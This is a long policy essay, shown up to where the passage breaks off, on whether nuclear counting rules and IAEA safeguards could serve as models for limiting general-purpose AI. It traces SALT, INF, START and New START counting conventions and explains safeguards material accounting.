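# Can numerical limits and civilian-military separation apply to general-purpose AI?

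## The two nuclear tools and the question they raise for AI

States have tried to limit nuclear weapons and slow their spread through arms control agreements, which have relied on two main tools. The first is a numerical limit, in which the parties cap the number of a defined item, such as warheads or missile launchers, and check each other's totals. The second is civilian-military separation, which uses rules and inspections to keep power stations, research reactors and the material inside them from being used in a weapons programme. Researchers and officials now ask whether either tool would work for general-purpose AI. These AI models can perform many unrelated tasks, so the same model may serve a hospital, a bank and an army.

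A missile silo is large, immobile and built for one purpose, so an analyst with satellite photographs can find and count it. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but its exterior reveals little about the work inside. In a single week, the operator could adapt one model to read X-ray images and another to pick artillery targets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) points out that the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

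### Limits, counting rules and verification

A numerical limit is clear only if the parties agree on how to count what it limits. New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that ran from 2011 to 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, but its negotiators still had to decide how many warheads to count for each bomber. They needed a counting rule, which is an agreed way to convert what an observer sees into a number that the parties can compare with the limit. They counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, which was inaccurate but gave them a number that nobody could dispute. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* calls the figure arbitrary and explains that neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count.

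Verification is how one party, or an international body, judges whether another is keeping an agreement. States verify partly with national technical means (their own satellites and remote sensors) and partly by sending inspectors. Neither method gives certainty, and each government makes a political choice about how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying the ban would require on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt that government would accept, and neither was a seismologist's calculation, as War on the Rocks recounts. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required on-site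 inspections.

Verification has been much stronger in some agreements than in others. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on their verification provisions, giving the most weight to the number of inspection mechanisms and the depth of access. START I, the predecessor of New START, scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82 because its members never agreed on a verification protocol. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the rest, but the team attributes the outliers more to politics than to the danger of the weapons. Washington and Moscow each had the motive and the means to demand strict checks of the other. The exact scores depend on weights the team chose, so the decimal places are not very reliable.

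### Checking between states and checking inside them

Writers on AI often conflate two kinds of nuclear verification. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), an essay by two specialists in nuclear weapons policy, distinguishes between them.

In arms-control verification, states agree on a protocol, and each then judges whether the other's observed behaviour fits it. They may check the number of weapons or the absence of nuclear tests. Verification can be extremely intrusive, as under the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. It can also be entirely remote, as with the worldwide network of sensors that monitors for nuclear explosions.

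Safeguards are a system of accounting and inspection that operates inside a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs it to establish that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Its inspectors try to detect, in good time, any diversion of enough nuclear material to matter for a weapon. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the agency's purposes, along with promoting peaceful nuclear energy and verifying compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons.

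The bilateral treaties therefore did little to separate civilian from military activity. They counted objects that everybody already knew to be weapons. New START even counted a long-range missile with a conventional warhead against the same limits as a nuclear one, so inspectors did not have to judge its purpose. The IAEA was mostly responsible for keeping civilian activity civilian, under other agreements and with different methods. The superpower treaties are thus the wrong precedent to cite as proof that states could keep civilian and military AI apart.

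The two kinds of checking are harder to separate for AI because private companies own so much of what a treaty would cover. War on the Rocks describes an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. That is a promise between states, as in arms control, but a joint secretariat would need records from laboratories and cloud companies in both countries to check it, which looks much more like the IAEA's work. At least one nuclear agreement, the 2015 deal with Iran, combined the two. It put numerical limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium in a programme that Iran described as civilian, and the IAEA checked them. The deal ranks fourth in Wan and colleagues' scores, at 48.82, and the United States later withdrew from it.

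Political will has been scarcer than technology throughout. Panda and McKeon grant that the available technology limited nuclear verification, but they see domestic and international politics as the main obstacle and expect the same for AI. New START lapsed on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that this left the two largest nuclear powers with no legally binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons. On AI, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents, neither of which includes verification. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these as confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstanding without limiting what either side may have.

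### How a general-purpose model is made and used

Whether anyone can count AI depends on the stage of a model's life, because there are different things to count at different stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages.

A general-purpose model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is recorded as a number called a weight. Developers train the network rather than writing instructions for each task. They feed it enormous quantities of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the network makes a mistake. This first stage, pre-training, lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.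 Engineers measure the effort as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Training compute attracts people who want something to limit because it is a large and fairly well-defined number. However, it measures effort, and some abilities emerge so unexpectedly that even people who know the full training set-up may not be able to predict them.

Pre-training yields a base model, which the developer then refines. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images, to make it better at one kind of work. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Refinement takes far less computation than pre-training, and a different company can do it in a different country. The developer also combines the model with other software to form a system. ChatGPT,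 for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other components to models such as GPT-5. Some of this software lets a model plan ahead and act on the outside world, so the same weights can do more in one product than in another.

Running the finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference, and it also uses chips. For years the main gains in ability came from bigger training runs, but Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have increasingly come from refining models after pre-training and from giving them more computing time to work through intermediate steps before they answer. A limit that applies only to the original training run would miss both of these sources of improvement.

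AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A trained model is a file of numbers, so copying it takes only some storage space, whereas building a second warhead takes about as much plutonium as the first. A developer may keep the file private and sell access over the internet, or publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and alter. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that very little can stop a model from spreading once it has been released openly, and that users can cheaply remove its safety restrictions by fine-tuning it on dangerous data.

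A developer can also transfer abilities from one model to another without copying weights. In distillation, the developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to Bengio and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $10,000 fine-tuning its V3 model this way, excluding the cost of pre-training.

A treaty could therefore count chips, training runs, models, copies or uses, and would get a different total for each. A count of chips would not show how many copies of a model were running abroad. Negotiators who chose to count models would have to decide whether a fine-tuned version is a new model, much as New START's negotiators had to decide how many warheads to count for each bomber.

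### Telling uses apart

Arms control scholars describe technologies with both military and civilian uses by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Missile silos are easy to tell from anything civilian. Biotechnology is a difficult case, according to War on the Rocks, because a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may hold valuable commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

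Nuclear technology falls somewhere between the two, and writers disagree about where. Klyman and Piliero see hard lines between its peaceful and military uses, since a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium and without reprocessing its spent fuel to extract plutonium. They find no such line in AI, where the same system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The contrast is real, but they overstate how separate the nuclear uses are. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and some countries reprocess spent fuel for civilian use. The IAEA has much more to inspect because of this overlap.

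### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

The nuclear comparison is common enough in work on AI to have a review literature. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched scholarly databases and the web for English-language works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and kept 43, which address four kinds of problem.

Some works go back to the first years of the nuclear age, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Others borrow from nuclear strategy. One proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts the logic of mutual destruction: a state would hold back from seeking dominance in AI because its rivals could attack the data centres and other infrastructure it would need. A third group, which includes the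 works that discuss numerical limits and civilian-military separation, uses treaties and the IAEA as models for international agreements and institutions. The remaining works draw lessons for safety regulation within one country from the licensing and oversight of nuclear power plants.

Forty-three works show that the comparison is popular among people who write proposals, but not that it holds. Hatz excluded works that make no recommendations or that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case. Her review also didn't cover magazines and newspapers, where some strong criticism of an "IAEA for AI" appeared. Most analyses of that idea in her set stress its limits as well as its attractions, citing the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, and the lack of any agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

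Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where nuclear technology and AI differ, because it supplies concepts, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. Even if she is right, that doesn't settle whether a counting rule or an inspection system would work for AI. Applying either one would mean transferring the tool itself, and Hatz accepts that direct transfer requires a much closer likeness between the two fields. She also reports that several of the researchers concluded it was more feasible to govern physical inputs such as chips than to monitor directly what AI systems can do.

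Others dispute that conclusion, and there are broadly four views. Some think states can neither cap general-purpose AI nor separate its civilian and military uses. A second group would count chips and computation. Baker (2023) argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with preparation, states could make verification no harder than what they have handled before. A third group would limit what systems can do, as shown by tests. A fourth would restrict uses and have governments exchange warnings, without capping the technology itself. Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact: whether a limit on computation remains meaningful as methods improve, whether tests can measure capabilities well enough to limit them, and whether an inspector could tell military AI from civilian AI.

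## How nuclear treaties counted weapons

The fullest record of numerical limits comes from five agreements that Washington and Moscow signed between 1972 and 2010. A long-range nuclear force has land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. Each ballistic missile carries one or more warheads and is fired from a launcher, which may be a silo, a truck or a submarine tube. Negotiators could count launchers, missiles or warheads. They began with launchers, which were the easiest to see, and spent much of the next forty years fixing the problems this caused.

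### SALT I and the launcher freeze

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in Moscow on 26 May 1972. In the text reproduced in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *SALT I Interim Agreement*, each side promised not to start building more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, this held the United States to its existing 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union to its 1,618. A protocol allowed the United States up to 710 launch tubes on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. To exceed its starting level, which was 656 tubes for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, a side had to retire one older launcher for each tube it added. The agreement did not cover bombers.

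The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that each government relied on its own satellites to check compliance, and that both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. Neither side sent inspectors. This largely explains why the agreement counted launchers rather than missiles or warheads. Satellites could easily find silos, but they could not detect a spare missile stored in a shed or show how many warheads were under a nose cone.

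The American delegation also tried to ban mobile ICBMs because they would be hard to verify, according to the Aerospace Corporation's account of the talks (2021). It dropped the demand to get an agreement, and instead announced that the United States would consider any deployment of mobile ICBMs inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

### How multiple warheads defeated the launcher count

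The number of launchers is a fair guide to the size of a nuclear force only if each launcher fires one warhead. By 1972 this was changing because engineers had developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads on a small platform that separates from the booster, manoeuvres, and releases the warheads one after another towards different targets.

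Article IV of SALT I allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles, so either could swap a single-warhead missile for one with several warheads without changing its total under the agreement. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States concentrated on MIRVs during this period, while the Soviet Union had more launchers.

Limiting one component of a system gives the other side a reason to improve the components that are not counted. Figures that the two governments later exchanged show that launcher counts no longer reflected the number of warheads. In November 1978 the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers and 656 submarine tubes, the same numbers as in 1972. By then 1,046 of those 1,710 launchers were of types that fired multiple-warhead missiles, according to the agreed data published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet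 Union had 704 such launchers out of 2,348. The 550 American silos in this category held Minuteman III missiles with up to three warheads each, so up to 1,650 warheads counted as 550 launchers.

### SALT II: counting by type and by test

Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* traces its main figures to a 1974 meeting at Vladivostok, where Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 for missile launchers and bombers combined and 1,320 for multiple-warhead systems. The text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) lowers the overall ceiling to 2,250 from the start of 1981. On the agreed data for 1978, the United States had 2,284 launchers and bombers and would have had to give up 34, while the Soviet Union had 2,504 and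 would have had to give up 254.

The negotiators still counted launchers and bombers, but they added lower limits within the overall limit of 2,250. No more than 1,320 could be launchers for multiple-warhead missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Of those, no more than 1,200 could be launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, and no more than 820 of those launchers could be on land.

To apply these ceilings, each side had to know which of the other's missiles carried several warheads, but satellites still couldn't see inside a nose cone. The negotiators therefore relied on flight tests, which each side could observe from a distance. If a type of missile had ever flown with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if the owner had also tested it with one. Similarly, once a side had tested a type of launcher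 with such missiles, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever was inside it. The treaty also counted every ICBM launcher around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet missile areas, as a multiple-warhead launcher, so that nobody had to judge them silo by silo.

This counting rule overcounted some missiles, but it was hard to evade. To keep a missile out of the category, a government had to avoid testing it with several warheads, and without those tests it could not rely on the multiple-warhead version.

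The negotiators also used flight tests to limit the number of warheads on each missile. Neither side could fit an existing type of ICBM with more warheads than it had already tested on that type. The Soviet RS-20 had flown with ten and the RS-18 with six. The American Minuteman III had flown with seven, but the United States had never deployed it with more than three and agreed not to do so while the treaty lasted. The negotiators limited the number of releasing manoeuvres in a test, whether or not a warhead came off, because a side could otherwise have rehearsed the release of twelve warheads with a missile that carried only ten.

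The negotiators also had to define a new type of ICBM, because each side could introduce only one. They settled on measurable features. A missile was new if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant, or if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight of the payload it could carry) differed by more than five per cent. The five per cent threshold has no special military meaning. To draw a similar line between a new AI model and a fine-tuned one, negotiators would first have to find features of a model that both sides could measure.

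### Aircraft that counted and aircraft that did not

Bombers posed a different problem because an air force can use the same airframe to drop bombs, refuel other aircraft or hunt submarines. SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible to the other side's satellites which showed that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. These features had to affect what the aircraft could do, so a different coat of paint would not have qualified, though the lack of a bomb bay might have.

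The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers from the same family as one of its heavy bombers, and it agreed to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The negotiators declared the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber, to be a different type in its existing configuration, but added that this set no precedent for other aircraft.

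The treaty used a weaker test to distinguish existing heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles from those without. An external difference was enough, even if it was not evidence that a bomber was unable to carry the missiles. The treaty also assumed that each bomber in the cruise-missile category carried the largest number of missiles for which any bomber of its type was equipped. Neither side could equip bombers of existing types for more than twenty missiles each.

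A government that wanted an aircraft left out of the count had to create these differences itself, by building or altering the aircraft so that a rival could see in satellite images what the plane was unable to do. A hospital's copy of an AI model would need some equivalent mark before anyone could exempt it from a limit on military models, but a file of weights has no physical features to photograph.

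The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances in the US Senate, and neither country ratified it. Both still kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### The INF Treaty: a limit of zero

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty removed most of the counting problem by setting the limit at zero. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. SALT II's definition of an ICBM began at 5,500 kilometres, so no ground-launched ballistic missile could fall between the two categories. The ban covered missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads, so inspectors did not have to tell them apart.

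A single confirmed missile is a violation under a limit of zero, but seeing one missile shows very little about compliance when the limit is 100. However, a ban makes secret stocks more valuable, since a side with fifty hidden missiles would face an opponent with none. The parties responded with far more intrusive checks than in the SALT agreements. In Baker's description, each side declared the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, and the other checked the declarations with satellites and on-site inspections. Most of the inspectors' work was simple measurement. Each side also posted inspectors permanently at the gates of the other's missile factories to check what came out.

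Baker notes that the two governments first accepted inspectors for intermediate-range missiles, where the stakes were lower, and only later for the long-range missiles on which their security depended. He finds that every strong nuclear verification system he reviewed followed a weaker one.

### START I and New START: counting warheads

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, applied on-site inspections to long-range forces and limited warheads themselves. It allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The parties had seven years to meet these limits, with an intermediate limit of 7,950 warheads, according to the treaty text published by the Aerospace Corporation.

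Most of the warheads in this count were "attributed", meaning that the parties agreed on a number for each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of missiles deployed. If the agreed number was eight, each missile of that type counted as eight warheads even if the owner had loaded only five, unless the owner followed a set procedure to lower the number. Inspectors therefore had to confirm only that a missile carried no more than its attributed number. This followed SALT II's reasoning about types, but the result was now a number of warheads.

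START I also capped the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 tonnes, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*. This was the closest any of the five agreements came to limiting what a whole missile force could do, because a missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads or heavier ones. New START, which Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, has no such limit.

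New START replaced attribution with an actual count for missiles. The text in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* sets three ceilings for each side:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on them;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed.

The ceiling of 800 limited how many empty launchers a side could keep ready to return to service. Each re-entry vehicle actually on a missile counted as one warhead, as did each deployed heavy bomber.

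Under an actual count, a missile that could carry eight warheads but was loaded with four counted as four, so the other side needed a way to check. Each side kept its entries in a shared database up to date and notified the other of changes. Inspectors could visit missile, submarine and air bases to confirm the number of warheads on deployed missiles. They could also visit other sites, including those declared closed, to check that they were not being used for banned purposes. Each side also continued to watch the other by satellite, under the same promises of non-interference as in 1972.

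The negotiators also had to decide when a weapon would start to count. An ICBM began to count when it first left its factory, a silo when workers first installed and closed its door, a submarine's launchers when the submarine was launched, and a bomber when its airframe first left the assembly building. Some missiles travel in sealed canisters, and nobody can see whether a canister is empty. A canister therefore counted as a missile from the moment it left a plant where workers install missiles in canisters until someone fired the missile or removed it for elimination. Most of these events happen outdoors or at a building's exit. AI models have no obvious equivalent, because a developer may train, use and alter a model without anything leaving the building.

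### What the number 1,550 measured

To see how New START counted weapons, suppose a country deploys 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 240 submarine missiles with four warheads each, and 60 heavy bombers that can each carry 16 nuclear weapons.

| What is counted | Land-based missiles | Submarine missiles | Bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 400 | 240 | 60 | 700 |
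| Warheads under New START | 400 | 960 | 60 | 1,420 |
| Weapons the force could deliver | 400 | 960 | 960 | 2,320 |

The country is exactly at the limit of 700 and is 130 warheads below the limit of 1,550. Yet it could load every bomber fully and deliver 2,320 weapons, 900 more than its official count and 770 above the warhead limit, without breaking any rule on numbers. To add more weapons within the same limits, it could replace 30 land-based missiles with 30 bombers. Its official count would still be 1,420, but it could then deliver 2,770 weapons.

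Critics noticed this immediately. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that the treaty might not reduce operational warheads at all. The previous agreement, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads and had no rule counting each bomber as one warhead. The State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* described the new limit as 30 per cent lower, measured from the top of that range. A country already at the bottom of the range would have needed a reduction of only 150 warheads, less than nine per cent, and could have met it by applying the new bomber rule without removing any warheads.

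The discrepancy also appeared in real arsenals. In February 2026, Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* cited expert estimates of about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads on each side, although both governments said they were observing the limit of 1,550. Much of the difference probably comes from the bomber rule, because independent analysts usually count the weapons stored at bomber bases.

Counting one weapon per bomber was a convention, like the five-per-cent rule in SALT II, and both governments knew how inaccurate it was. The critics' arithmetic was right, but they treated the count as a measure of destructive power. The bombers normally carried no nuclear weapons, so a count of those actually on board would often have been zero, which would have been more misleading than one.

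The convention was tolerable partly because each side could calculate the worst case. The number of bombers was limited and visible, and each government had a good idea of how many weapons a bomber could carry. An AI treaty could also use a rough convention, such as counting every training run above a certain size as one, but nobody can yet say with similar confidence what the model from a single run might be able to do.

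### The record on compliance

Sceptics think this counting was largely wasted because Moscow cheated. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that the Soviets, and later the Russians, had an "extremely poor track record of compliance", while America's institutions prevented it from cheating in return. The complaint goes back to the SALT years, when the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that Moscow had deliberately left terms in SALT I vague where a clear definition would have restricted missiles it was developing or about to test.

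The documents partly support this. SALT I prohibited both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of a heavy missile. The Americans then announced their own, based on the volume of the largest light missile in service. Because the Soviet Union had not accepted that definition, it could exploit the disagreement by fielding a missile that the United States considered heavy, without violating the treaty. SALT II closed this gap with a definition based on launch weight and throw-weight. The Soviet Union also committed an outright violation. In 1989 its government admitted that its radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the companion to SALT I that limited missile defences.

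Baker's review found no known major failure of verification under INF, START I or New START, the three bilateral agreements with inspectors. He counts at most a few attempts at serious violations and finds that the other side detected all of them. His example is the development of a banned type of missile, and the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 over a Russian missile of that kind. His finding is limited because the record would not include a violation that nobody discovered.

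Baker is writing about detection and the sceptics mostly about behaviour, so both can be right. Dodge and Hochberg's better historical example is the Treaty of Versailles. The other powers knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the will to respond. The end of the INF Treaty also supports their point, since verification gave the United States evidence of Russia's missile and time to react, but could not make Russia give it up.

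Their general claim about compliance is too broad, though, because it lumps together different kinds of obligation. The parties kept to the numerical ceilings better than to some of the other terms. Both observed SALT II's ceilings for years although neither had ratified the treaty. In February 2026 Trump said New START was being "grossly violated". However, *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, an ABC News report carried by WHEE, noted that Washington had accused Russia of blocking inspections but never of exceeding the limits. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told ABC that American intelligence could judge Russian compliance on its own.

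Her assurance is stronger for some numbers than for others. Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't count the warheads on a missile any better than they could in 1972. By the time the treaty ended, no American inspector had looked at a Russian missile since 2020, and the ceiling of 700 missiles and bombers was much easier to check than the ceiling of 1,550 warheads.

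### The end of New START

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the two governments extended the treaty in 2021 for five more years. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while NATO openly sought its defeat in Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia also stopped sending the data that the treaty required. For the treaty's last three years, each side said it was observing the limits, but the treaty's system for checking those claims was no longer working.

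In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but the Kremlin said it received no official answer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reports that Trump called that day for experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", though no negotiations were under way. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* described strategic weapons as being without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. That is slightly imprecise, since SALT I was to last only five years and SALT II never entered into force.

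The obstacle to a successor treaty was disagreement over which countries to include. The United States wanted China included, and Russia replied that Britain and France should then be included too. China refused, saying its forces were not on the same level as America's. Experts expected China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. An equal ceiling near the old one would hardly restrict China, while a lower ceiling for China alone would require it to accept permanent inferiority. Both sides accepted unequal limits in SALT I because each was ahead in something, but it is harder to see what China would get in exchange for a lower one.

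Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

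## How nuclear agreements kept civilian and military activity apart

Washington and Moscow could count missiles without asking what they were for, but inspectors of reactors and enrichment plants have to ask, because the same equipment can make fuel or bomb material. Some writers on AI think nuclear technology had a clear line between peaceful and military use from the start, and that inspectors only had to enforce it. If they are right, the IAEA's experience is a poor guide to a technology without such a line. If governments drew the line themselves, they may be able to draw one for other technologies.

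### Whether the line was there to begin with

Klyman and Piliero see hard lines between civilian and military uses, and even say that bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose. They also point to American nuclear agreements with nearly 50 countries. Under these agreements, they say, the partner receives fuel for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, and agrees not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors, which are better suited to making plutonium for weapons.

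American officials in the 1950s and 1960s saw no clear line between civilian and military nuclear activity. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) collects their assessments from American archives. In 1955 Gerard Smith of the State Department warned that many countries with atomic energy ambitions could produce large amounts of material equally useful for peace or war. Two years later the CIA thought a country with fairly large civilian reactors and processing plants could start a weapons programme with relatively little extra investment. A 1963 intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". In 1968 the State Department concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be closest to a bomb.

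Nuclear agreements relied on inspection to keep civilian and military activity apart. In 1955, British experts held that only an effective system of inspection and accounting could stop a government from diverting power-station fuel to weapons. The American official Philip Farley wrote in 1967 that a state could often locate another's nuclear facilities on its own, but usually needed inspections to determine what went on inside them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 followed this reasoning. It allowed states that renounced nuclear weapons to enrich uranium and separate plutonium if they let the IAEA verify that the use was peaceful.

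Vaynman and Volpe chose these passages to support a theory about dual-use technology, and officials who wanted inspections had a reason to stress the danger. Even so, the passages are consistent across several agencies and thirteen years.

As Klyman and Piliero say, the nuclear fuel cycle has convenient places to put a rule, since a country that buys its fuel abroad does not need enrichment or reprocessing plants. But they are wrong about the purpose of reprocessing. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021), the United States developed the process for its wartime bombs, and scientists later found civilian applications when people feared, without good reason, that cheap uranium would run out. The agreements with nearly 50 countries are also evidence against a natural line between civilian and military activity.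 The partners had to promise not to enrich, because owning a light-water reactor does not prevent a country from building an enrichment plant next door.

Governments accepted inspectors partly because nuclear sites are isolated. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that the officials worried about exposing anything outside the civilian nuclear programme, since an inspector in a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

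### How safeguards work

A government under safeguards first declares to the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility and the quantity, form and location of the nuclear material there. Inspectors compare the building with the declared design, because an undeclared pipe could let material bypass the points where the operator measures it.

The operator then keeps accounts, much as a shop does for its stock. At intervals, usually once a year, staff measure everything on site and calculate a material balance:

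material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If staff find 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. In a power station the unaccounted-for amount should be zero, because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count. It is almost never zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because weighing and sampling are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes.

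In a large plant, these errors can hide large losses of plutonium. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its yearly balance has a standard error of one per cent, that error is 80 kg. Inspectors who accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty would have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg, and they would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a theft only if it reached about 263 kg. Monthly balances with the same percentage error would lower that second figure to about 22 kg for a sudden theft, but a thief could still avoid detection by taking a little each month.

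Inspectors also use seals and cameras. Once they have measured a container's contents, they can seal it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, they do not have to measure again. Cameras record movements at hatches and spent-fuel ponds. These devices preserve what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. If inspectors lose it, they have to find and measure the material again.

Inspectors compare the operator's books with the reports the government sent to the IAEA. They count items, measure a random selection and send samples to laboratories. They may also wipe surfaces for tiny particles, which can reveal undeclared enrichment. Many countries have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

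Inspectors also need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", which its 2022 glossary, as quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The table of values in a copy held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives:

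- 8 kg of plutonium;
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235;
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20 per cent.

A country may lawfully hold hundreds of significant quantities, since these figures are not limits. They help to set the goal of inspection, which is to detect the loss of one significant quantity. In the imaginary plant above, the 263 kg loss that inspectors could reliably detect from a yearly balance is about 33 significant quantities of plutonium.

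The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, and critics think they are much too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, or roughly 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. If the critics are right, a government could divert enough for several bombs and still stay below the amount inspectors are trying to detect. The significant quantity is a convention, like New START's rule of counting one warhead per bomber. But the physics of a chain reaction limits the range of plausible values, and no comparable figure exists for AI.

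### How much of the work is finished at reactor grade

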